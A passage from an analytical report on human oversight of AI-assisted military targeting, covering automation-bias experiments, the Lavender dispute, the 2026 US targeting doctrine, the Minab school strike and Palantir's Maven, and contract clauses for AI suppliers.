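If 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors miss 10, while reviewers who catch 20% miss 40. These numbers are also illustrative, because there is no public data on the real catch rate in any targeting headquarters.

| Wrong recommendations among 1,000 | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 20% |
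|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 get through | 40 get through |
| 10 | 2 get through | 8 get through |

A more accurate system may therefore be barely safer if its reviewers become less careful. If engineers cut the number of errors from 50 to 10, but the reviewers relax and catch only 20% of them instead of 80%, the number of wrong strikes falls only from 10 to 8. This is a realistic worry, because a reviewer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect a bad one next. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of research which found that people followed bad advice more often when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

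Reviewers can also be too suspicious. If they reject 10% of the 950 correct recommendations, the force loses 95 valid targets. Some of those may be launchers that fire the next day, so a commander can't judge reviewers only by how often they reject recommendations.

### Experiments on following AI advice

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the system raised no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

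*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the broadest experiment, run in 2022. It tested about 9,000 adults, rather than officers, in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with either seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

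People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more ready to rely on it than none at all. But the differences are small, and the percentages include changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on AI rather than mistakes. Participants also relied more on advice in the harder rounds and less if they had done well in practice.

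The later West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues did measure mistakes, and its cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8% of cases in which they could have spotted the error. Officers in an operation may catch fewer errors, because the experiment's conditions were unusually favourable. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer in a headquarters often sees the recommendation first. The researchers also left out the rounds in which one identifying feature was completely hidden, but an officer reviewing an image of a launcher under netting may see nothing that contradicts the system. The survey didn't test errors of omission, and it took a median of 12 minutes, so it can't show how people perform in the tenth hour of a shift.

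Two experiments with Israeli military personnel come closer to real targeting, because the 2,015 participants used a replica of an AI system from actual targeting work. According to the abstract of the study, *Black Box Warfare*, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, participants showed strong algorithm aversion (reluctance to rely on an algorithm), especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations of the system's recommendations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

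This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically trust a machine when lives are at stake. According to a reader's summary below Schneier's post, the experiments compared recommendations from AI with those from human analysts. Someone can trust AI less than they trust an analyst and still fail to notice that either has picked the wrong building. Aversion to AI also helps only when the AI's recommendation is bad.

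In an Australian study run in 2024, participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labels made no significant difference. The scenes were fairly simple, and participants felt confident in what they saw. The labels might have more influence on an analyst looking at blurred video from several kilometres away, who has less reason for confidence.

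### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claim that reviewers merely approved an AI's choices concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. An April 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 and Local Call described heavy reliance on Lavender's target lists and checks that were shorter than the usual standard. The Cove lists the most disputed figures as 37,000 targets, a 10% error rate, and 20 seconds to consider a recommendation.

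The army, which calls Lavender a database, rejected this account. It said its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". It called the figures "baseless in fact" and said the report reflected a misunderstanding of its directives and international law.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, also think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. If so, the most important human decision was how much uncertainty to accept, and somebody made it before any reviewer saw a name.

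With 37,000 targets, the disputed figures make a large difference. An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 wrong entries, and a rate of 1% would mean 370. Checking each entry for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours. Checking each for 200 seconds would take about 2,056 hours, which ten people on eight-hour shifts could finish in 26 days. So if reviewers had only 20 seconds per entry, a lack of staff is a poor explanation, and someone probably decided that more checking wasn't worth the delay.

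The experiments with Israeli personnel don't settle the dispute, because they could show how individuals react to a recommendation, but a soldier in a real headquarters also has orders, a queue of other targets and a superior who wants results. The Cove's article concludes that if +972 is right, Israel's procedures were inadequate for the tempo, and if the army is right, they were too poorly documented to withstand an independent review. Records of how long reviewers spent on each recommendation, and how many they rejected, would help resolve the dispute.

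### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

The US military expects to rely less on people approving an AI system's actions and more on people monitoring them. Its April 2026 joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces choose what to strike, is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. The newest public version dates from 2018. NDTV carried the fullest version of Bloomberg's report on the 2026 doctrine.

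In a new chapter on the future, the doctrine predicts a shift from today's systems, in which "a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That could cover very different actions. Monitoring is probably enough when an AI sends a drone back for a second look, but if the AI starts an attack, the supervisor faces the same problem as the woman watching 20 drones.

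The doctrine also warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It says decisions made with AI raise "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and need "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not supply them. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that automation doesn't replace human thinking. Whatever tools they use, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area, and for obeying the law of war.

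These warnings are hard to reconcile with the doctrine's expectation that AI will shorten the time from detection to strike and raise the tempo of operations. If the tempo doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer has half as long to provide the oversight the doctrine calls for. The Pentagon could avoid this by adding reviewers or by saving time elsewhere, for instance in moving data between systems.

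The Pentagon's public position is more cautious than its doctrine. An official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. On 25 June, the day of the report, the Pentagon announced AI tools that would continuously scan intelligence and offer commanders options. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that the tools are meant to "compress the time" this takes, but not to select or strike targets by themselves. The Pentagon could hold both positions sincerely, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine chapter concerns the future.

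### Safeguards at the moment of decision

The Cove's article proposes several procedures that a unit could adopt without waiting for new doctrine. It offers them as exemplars for units to try, so there are no results yet.

In the simplest procedure, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model version and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each item by name. Pilots and air traffic controllers use similar read-backs to catch misheard instructions. For a targeting system, a read-back could reveal that the supplier had changed the model overnight, or that an ally had provided the data. It takes perhaps 15 seconds. It can't reveal that the target is wrong, because the operator is repeating what the system produced. The article also proposes that units tag recommendations that come from a recently updated model or from data of unknown origin. A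 tag wouldn't stop a strike, but it would require fuller records and could trigger a review afterwards.

The article's legal script has five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence that doesn't depend on the AI and what the legal officer would want to know with ten more seconds. These are good questions, but the legal officer in the article's scenario has 30 seconds, or six seconds per question.

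A second approver can catch errors that the first one missed, but may catch few if she mostly trusts her colleague. If 10 wrong recommendations get past the first approver, a second who catches 80% of them leaves 2, while one who catches just 20% leaves 8. Research on aircrews suggests this could happen. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes NASA experiments in which some crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper ones. When the cues were wrong, crews with the electronic checklists followed them more often, and they talked less with each other before deciding. A second approver should therefore probably examine the evidence and record an opinion before seeing the first approver's answer. Doing this for every target would double the work, so The Cove's article proposes requiring a second approver only above a set threshold,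 such as a certain risk to civilians.

Independent verification is the best supported of these safeguards. The 2025 research review that Kahn and colleagues draw on for their design advice favours systems that encourage people to check outputs for themselves. The review is no substitute for a trial in a targeting headquarters, and it doesn't settle what counts as independent. The April doctrine suggests that AI could compare data from several platforms to confirm a target. But if the same model interprets the images from all of them, it may make the same mistake each time. Some experts told Bloomberg that software could compare targets with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. Such a check would be cheap, and its appeal is obvious after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

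Separate sources can also agree and be wrong when no AI is involved. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a US Army Ranger platoon. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The intercepts may have led everyone to expect an enemy, making the later reports less independent than they seemed. Ramos thinks AI that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped.

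A review after a strike can't prevent that strike, but it can show whether the other safeguards work. The Cove's article proposes that each unit record the model, the confidence score and the evidence the unit checked, then pass the records up so that units can be compared. Annett and Giordano want a continuous archive that also includes what operators entered. These records would show how quickly reviewers decide, but not how many errors they miss, because some mistaken strikes may never be discovered.

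A headquarters could measure this by planting false targeting recommendations, provided the software blocks any strike on them. Airport security systems similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the headquarters could estimate their true catch rate at about 67% to 89%. That range is wide, but a commander could still tell from it whether she was closer to the 80% or the 20% in the example.

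### When limits are better than hurried approval

A commander who sets limits the day before can study maps, consult lawyers and ask for more surveillance, while an officer with 86 seconds to decide can do almost none of this. If control means influence over what happens, setting limits in advance may give people more control, even though nobody approves each attack. The limits also still work when jamming cuts the link to the weapon.

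Limiting where a system operates can also prevent more errors than reviewers catch. The model in the earlier examples wrongly flags 1% of the objects that are not targets. In a district with 5,000 such objects, it raises about 50 false alarms, and reviewers who catch 80% of them miss about 10. If the commander confines the system to an area with 100 such objects, it raises about one false alarm, even without review. This restriction works only if the enemy is also in that area.

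The main objection is that circumstances change after the commander decides. Dean Korsak, a retired US Air Force officer, compares autonomous weapons with landmines in remarks to Task & Purpose. Soldiers limit a mine to some extent by choosing where to lay it and what sets it off, but it can't tell friend from foe and is hard to recall. A weapon that shuts down after 40 minutes is much less dangerous than a mine that lasts for decades, but a ferry could still arrive within those 40 minutes.

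Ramos has a different objection, which is that autonomous weapons won't work in close combat on the ground, though he accepts that they may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in orderly airspace. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a person has to judge which from the context. A commander can tell a weapon to attack one type of radar, but she can't describe "a child planting a bomb" in a way that lets a sensor reliably distinguish it from the other possibilities. Ramos's own experience also shows that people get such judgments wrong, though that doesn't mean a machine would do better.

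Annett and Giordano object to any removal of human approval because they believe only people can assess proportionality, the balance between civilian harm and military advantage. They accept that approval will cause some delay and think the better judgment justifies it. Their argument is persuasive for targets near civilians, provided the person has time to make the assessment. It is weaker for a radar on an empty stretch of sea, where the commander can estimate the possible harm before launch. Limits on the weapon also need to be narrow to protect people. For example, permission to attack "military vehicles" across a province for a month leaves nearly every important decision to the weapon.

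The right form of supervision depends on the place and the target. Over open sea, a commander could reasonably rely on tight limits and a supervisor who can cancel the mission. Over a town, she should keep approval for each strike and limit recommendations to a number her staff can examine properly. Raising the alert threshold to cut recommendations from 1,000 a day to 200 would give ten reviewers 72 minutes for each instead of 14. She would miss some real targets, but that may be acceptable in a town.

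## A worked case: the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran, the US military hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One of them was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, where pupils were in morning classes. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Analysts, lawyers and commanders had reportedly reviewed the target using AI-enabled software, and none of them stopped the attack.

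### What is official and what is not

The US government has said little on the record. On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which carried out the attack, said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. President Trump at first blamed Iran. By June he was saying "Mistakes are made" and "Nobody did that on purpose", according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), but neither he nor Cooper explained how a school became a target.

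Almost everything known about the strike comes from unnamed officials. In March the New York Times reported the findings of a preliminary military inquiry. In September a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, added details from officials directly involved in the Pentagon's fuller investigation. These officials know the case well, but outsiders can't check their account against the documents, and some of the officials may have colleagues to protect.

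Evidence from outside the government is firmer. Munitions experts found that fragments from the site were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* notes that only the United States is known to use Tomahawks in this war. Commercial satellite images show how the site had changed.

Bloomberg's investigation reported that two missiles hit the school, while Just Security describes three impacts. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first impact and phoned their parents, and the second missile hit that room. Nobody outside the military knows whether anyone could have reassessed the attack after the first missile landed.

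Counts of the dead also vary. Iranian health officials soon reported more than 165, according to ProPublica. Later in March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) gave at least 175, the figure from Iran's ambassador to the UN. Minab's prosecutor eventually settled on 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children. These last two counts are probably more reliable, since the people compiling them had months to identify the dead. The prosecutor's list of pupils has 73 boys and 47 girls, although many early reports called the school a girls' school.

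### What the Maven Smart System does

Central Command planned the opening attack with Palantir's Maven Smart System. The system combines more than 150 data sources, including satellite images and intelligence records, and lets staff plan and coordinate operations in a single program. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it can suggest targets and help staff rank them and choose munitions. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for the system.

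Five people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that American and Israeli forces were both using Maven in the war, according to a March article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cooper confirmed that his command used "a variety of advanced AI tools". He also said that people make the final decisions about what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express.

Finding a target in an image is a different task from organising records about a target that analysts identified years ago. Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Guard base in Minab was fixed and well known, so an image-recognition model may never have examined the school. Officials told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets and that it was then recommended as a target for the first day. They didn't make clear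 whether the software or a person recommended it.

### A wrong label and a note that never reached it

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that Livingstone cites. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, all visible from above. It had also had an online presence for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

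The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with intelligence on foreign forces, still listed the building as part of the base. Central Command used this outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry, cited in ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026).

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a computer system that wasn't connected to the main database planners use for targeting. The military therefore had a useful warning for nearly seven years, but it never reached the target list. Officials haven't said why nobody copied the note into the main database, or whether the analyst recognised the building as a school.

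The wrong label may have been hard to spot because the school was next to a real Guard base. Satellite photos show that the attack also hit at least five buildings inside the Guard compound, according to another March article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A reviewer who checked whether the Guard had a base at this location would have found one, so catching the error required checking whether the school building was still part of it.

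### The last days before the strike

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack. According to The New Indian Express, which draws on Bloomberg's report, the collapse of negotiations left the military only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's objectives. Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

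That figure describes the preparation of lists, so it doesn't mean that each target received only a few minutes of review. Officials said the Minab site went through the usual stages and that confidence in its military label remained high throughout. Those stages traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Albergotti's sources say reviewers would normally have looked over the targets again in the final 24 to 48 hours. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison.

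But every reviewer seems to have started from the same wrong record. A lawyer who asks whether the law permits an attack on a naval base will correctly answer yes, but that answer doesn't apply to a school. American targeting doctrine addresses this problem. As Just Security explains, targeting officers are supposed to use current data and review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting a label from a database. Central Command's targeting officers, lawyers and approving commander shared that duty, whatever software they used.

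### The missing civilian-harm review

The Pentagon had also set up teams to look for this kind of mistake. The Biden administration expanded them after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The teams worked with commanders on target planning, checked that targets were military, and helped compile lists of places not to strike, including schools, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*.

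Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the staff of these teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were not mandatory.

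To see how much the cuts could matter, suppose a team had three 12-hour days to check 1,000 targets. Ten people sharing the work would have about 22 minutes for each target, enough to look at a recent image and search for the site online. One person would have about two minutes. But even the full team could have missed the school, especially if it had checked the target against the same database. The officials also couldn't say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

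### What staff expected of Maven

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target, officials told Bloomberg. The officials didn't know where that expectation came from. They also said some staff relied too much on the AI in the system.

Palantir denies that it promised such a check. Its spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts partly supported this, saying the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality. They added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

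The company may be right about the contract, but Maven may still have contributed to the mistake. Software can work as designed and still mislead the people using it, as Patriot crews found in 2003. Palantir also has a commercial interest in the outcome, and outsiders can't check its claim that evidence is missing. The military may find it convenient to blame a misunderstanding about software for its own failure to do work that its doctrine required.

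Maven could compare the 2019 note with the official label only if it had access to the note and a function for making the comparison, and nobody has shown publicly that it had either. Staff could understandably have expected it to flag the disagreement, since it brings together 150 sources. According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir employees, some of them former senior officers, work at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. Staff could presumably have asked them what the software checked.

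A screen may show no warning because the software checked the record and found nothing wrong, or because it never checked. Staff who assumed it had checked could take the lack of a warning as reassurance, a form of automation bias. A commander can guard against this by having her staff write down what a system does not check and name the person who checks it. Palantir and some of Central Command's staff each seem to have thought the other was responsible for checking the age of the Minab record.

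### Features Palantir added afterwards

After the strike, Palantir built new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. They look for facts that would rule the target out, and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies.

These functions are a sensible improvement, and they show that Palantir thought software could help with the problem, but not that the company had a duty to provide them earlier. There are no public figures for how many outdated records the functions find or miss, or how often they raise false alarms. An obvious test would be to run them on the Minab file as it stood on 27 February, with the recent satellite images but without the later news reports.

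As with any improvement in accuracy, the gain could disappear if reviewers relax and leave the checking to the software.

### Three explanations of the error

Albergotti argues that people, not AI, caused the strike. Analysts had failed to correct the database, and he thinks AI would probably have caught the mistake because it can search far more information. Similar errors happened before such software existed. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. In 1991 it destroyed an Iraqi bomb shelter full of civilians because of faulty intelligence, as Straight Arrow News reports in *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls’ school*.

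These cases show that a wrong label is enough to cause a disaster without AI, but not that this particular error would have gone uncorrected in a process without Maven. Albergotti wrote his account in March, before officials told Bloomberg about the reliance on the software, and parts of it describe what the military normally does rather than what it did at Minab.

The opposite argument is that Maven made people less likely to question the label. Just Security suggests that a system like Maven may have "laundered" an old mistake by making it look like the result of careful analysis. The officials' account of what staff expected supports this, but it concerns "some" staff, and nobody has said whether they included the people who reviewed the school.

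A third explanation is that haste and staff cuts were mainly to blame. Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, found that far more sites were targeted in the first days of the war than in any recent American or Israeli campaign, according to The Intercept (2026). With a slower timetable and a full civilian-harm team, somebody might have looked at a recent image. The rush explains why the last chance to correct the label was missed, but not why the label stayed wrong between 2019 and 2026.

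The three explanations overlap, and the officials described a series of small failures. Still, the right remedy depends on how much each explanation mattered. The table lists evidence that would help to distinguish between them.

| Evidence | Points to old data | Points to reliance on Maven | Points to haste and staff cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of what reviewers opened | They checked every source they could reach, and all of them showed a base | They had recent images but didn't open them because Maven showed no warning | They wanted to check but had no time or nobody to do it |
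| Outdated labels on other targets | As many got through in campaigns without Maven | More got through once staff used Maven, at the same tempo | More got through in the final days than in earlier planning |
| A replay of the Minab file with new teams | Teams without Maven and with plenty of time also approve the strike | Teams with Maven miss the error more often than teams without it | Teams with more time or a civilian-harm specialist catch it |

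The military could run the replay itself, using officers who don't know the case, though after so much publicity it would have to disguise the location. It should also publish Maven's logs, or at least let independent investigators read them. The logs should show who nominated the site, how the software ranked it, and whether the screen displayed the date of the last review.

On the evidence so far, the outdated label was the only necessary cause. If the database had been correct, neither Maven nor a tight deadline would have put the school on the target list. But any large database will contain some outdated labels, and the later checks exist to find them. Correcting this one record would not help another commander whose staff assume that software has checked the others.

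### The UN mission's findings

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, set up in 2022, published its conclusions on 17 September. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The school was a clearly identifiable civilian building, and the mission found no evidence of military use. The mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target more than negligence, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. Hindustan Times notes that the report is not binding. Whether these facts would make any individual criminally liable is a separate legal question.

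Unlike the officials, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true, since someone who thought the building was part of a base would find a report of a commander inside more plausible. But if such a report prompted the strike, the old label would be only part of the explanation, and investigators would also need to know when the report arrived and who checked it.

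Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The mission presumably had no access to American planners' records when it judged what they knew, so its finding of recklessness is harder to assess than its finding that the building was visibly a school.

It reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd the same day. Central Command had said in March that American forces launched no strikes into the city that day.

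### The American response and the unpublished report

The US government rejected the UN report without publishing an alternative account. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible, according to Crust News. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

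News reports also cast doubt on how thoroughly the military investigated. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Crust News, a small outlet openly hostile to the administration, summarises the CNN report as saying that nobody ever ordered the review. The Pentagon's separate investigation did go ahead, and service members involved in the strike gave interviews.

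Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to Hegseth told some staff they intended to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said at the time that the investigation was still going on.

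The elections have passed, and the report does not appear to have come out. On 22 November, The Atlantic wrote that Congress and the public still had no explanation for the strike, according to Al-Manar's *The Atlantic accuse l’administration Trump de cacher des informations*. Al-Manar belongs to Hezbollah, an ally of Iran, but here it is only relaying the American magazine's article.

Congress may compel the Pentagon to hand over the investigation's final report. The House committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. But under the House version, the 30 days would start only when the investigation was complete, so the Pentagon could delay the deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as ongoing.

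## Writing the contract with the supplier

Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but Palantir says it never took on that job. The people who write a contract can settle who is responsible for such tasks before anyone uses the software, if they think to raise the question. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that studies armed conflict, calls procurement a "pivotal mechanism" for putting governments' promises about responsible military AI into practice. Commanders seldom help write the contract, but it can determine whether their staff may test the system, read its logs or refuse an update.

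### From a finished article to a continuing service

An army that wants a new lorry traditionally writes a specification and invites manufacturers to bid. Inspectors check that the lorry carries the required load up the required slope, and the army refuses to pay if it doesn't. Once the army has accepted the lorry, its own mechanics maintain it for decades with the maker's manuals and spare parts, and only the army makes changes to it.

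An army that buys an AI model as a service pays for access to it, often by subscription. The supplier usually runs the model on servers it controls and keeps altering it. An acceptance test covers only the version tested, which the supplier may replace weeks later. The army therefore has to keep testing throughout the contract, and it needs the power to refuse a bad version at any point.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four American agencies, including four at the Pentagon, and found that most of the contracts were for services. Officials on the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared infrastructure for AI, told the auditors that developing a system for five years and then merely maintaining it doesn't fit how AI works. Officials who manage some of the most sophisticated systems said results depended more on the quality of the supplier's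 service than on the quality of its algorithm.

The Defense Innovation Board (2018), a panel of outside experts advising the Pentagon, had recommended part of this change years earlier. It wanted contracts to provide for continuous development instead of maintenance, and to require suppliers to hand over the source code of all purpose-built software. The second recommendation is less useful for a learned model, whose behaviour depends on its weights and training data. The code that runs a neural network can be short and widely available, and an army that received only the code would not have the trained model.

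Buyers are also looking for faster ways to contract. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, long enough for a supplier that updates its product every ten weeks to release ten versions. Buyers can save time by placing an order under an existing contract or by signing an "other transaction agreement", which is mostly exempt from federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed such agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with four leading AI companies.

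Other transaction agreements can attract firms that have never worked for the government, but GAO warns that they may reduce accountability and transparency. Negotiators also have to remember which terms they need, because these agreements fall outside the ordinary rules that supply many standard clauses.

### What the supplier knows and keeps

A customer who uses a model over a network can only send it inputs and read the outputs, and can't take it apart as army mechanics can take apart a lorry. The supplier knows which examples it trained the model on, which earlier versions failed, what other customers have complained about and what it plans to change next. This is ordinary business information, and a contract can require the supplier to share it.

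The customer also has valuable data. Each time an analyst corrects a flag from "launcher" to "fuel lorry", she creates a training example that the supplier could not easily get elsewhere. The contract should state who owns these corrections and whether the supplier may use them in products for other customers. Officials on some of the more established programmes told GAO that the government should prioritise owning data over owning algorithms. This seems right, because an algorithm may be out of date within months, and a rival firm can train a new model on good data.

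Writing such terms is difficult. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs a Maven programme, brought lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers together for two days to work out its data and intellectual property rights. Afterwards, its officials told the auditors that they still needed more training.

### The chain from developer to commander

A commander usually has no direct contact with the company that trained the model. At least two other organisations stand between them, and each has information that the others need.

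| Link in the chain | What it knows best | What it often doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training data, and what changed between versions | Where the armed forces use the model, and what an error costs there |
| Integrator | How the model connects to maps, sensors and databases | What the next version of the model will do differently |
| Programme office | The contract, the budget and the test reports | How crews use the system under pressure |
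| Commander | The enemy, the terrain and the rules for the operation | Whose model is behind the screen, and what the contract promises |

Suppose a commander notices that the system misses launchers in dusty weather. Her staff report this to the programme office, which tells the integrator, which tells the developer. Because the operation is secret, the developer may receive only a note saying that a customer has complained about accuracy. Its engineers can't fix the problem without knowing about the dust.

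In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) examine integrators, the people in the middle of this chain. They focus on the decision to go to war, and their main example is a hypothetical government that brings an off-the-shelf language model into its deliberations. They describe integrators as in a "sandwich position" between developers, who often know little about war or politics, and users, who often have little technical training. Integrators have to understand both groups but may have less power than the users. A minister or general can overrule them, or dismiss them if they are outside consultants, which may make them reluctant to report risks.

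An integrator also has limited influence over an off-the-shelf model. It can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on specialised material) but can't have the developer rebuild the core. Müller and colleagues write that such models come with practically no documentation, so the integrator has to work out their behaviour from scratch. They also warn that an update to the core model can "wreak havoc" on the finished system.

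For example, an integrator's program might put a red border around any intelligence summary that contains the words "not confirmed". If the developer releases a new version of its model that tends to use "unverified" instead, the red borders will disappear, even though the summaries are as accurate as before and the developer's tests find no fault.

The study is a conceptual analysis, not a survey of working integrators, and some of the difficulties it describes are smaller in targeting. A country rarely decides to go to war, so an integrator has few past cases to test a system against. A targeting headquarters makes many similar decisions and has more users who can try the system. But the imbalance of power probably exists there too. An engineer on a six-month contract may hesitate to tell a general that the system he prefers isn't ready. The programme office could write a contract that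 lets the integrator's staff report safety concerns directly to the office and bars the integrator from punishing them for doing so.

The government often has a contract only with the integrator, so a promise about updates does not bind the developer unless the integrator's own contract with the developer repeats it. Lawyers call this "flowing down" a clause. Without this, the integrator may promise the government 30 days' notice of a change but learn about the change only on the day it happens.

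### Clauses on testing and documentation

To meet a deadline, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ordered AI software for natural disaster planning under an existing contract. Its officials told GAO that the contract's terms then prevented them from requiring the supplier to carry out tests after the award. A targeting headquarters under the same terms would have to rely on the supplier's own figures.

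A clause on test access should let government testers run the exact version that units will use, on images the supplier never sees. It should also set the price of that access, because a supplier that charges for each query could make proper testing unaffordable. Comparing versions on 10,000 recorded scenes after each of 26 updates a year takes at least 260,000 queries.

The supplier should also keep records of its training data, showing where and when the images were collected, who labelled them and what they leave out. Without those records, a commander may not learn until the first snowfall that her launcher model was trained without images of snow. If the developer later finds that an enemy has tampered with a set of images, the programme office will also need the records to work out which versions of the model were trained on it.

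Another clause should require the supplier to list the failures it knows about and add to the list when it finds more. Otherwise the supplier could know that the model mistakes one make of fuel lorry for a launcher and have no contractual duty to mention it. Some suppliers may protect themselves with pages of vague warnings, so the clause can require each entry to give the conditions in which the failure occurs and how often the supplier has seen it.

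### Clauses on updates, logs and incidents

The White House memorandum aims to stop companies from materially altering important AI systems without the government's approval, but a contract has to specify how much notice the supplier must give. At ten field trials a day, two weeks' notice allows 140 trials of the altered system. If all of them succeed, the military can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 47 with 95% confidence. A month's notice allows 300 trials, which, also without a failure, would rule out rates above about 1 in 100.

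The supplier must also keep the old version running until the force has approved the new one. Otherwise, a commander who refuses an update loses the system. Urgent security repairs need an exception, but the supplier should report them the same day and not change the model's weights.

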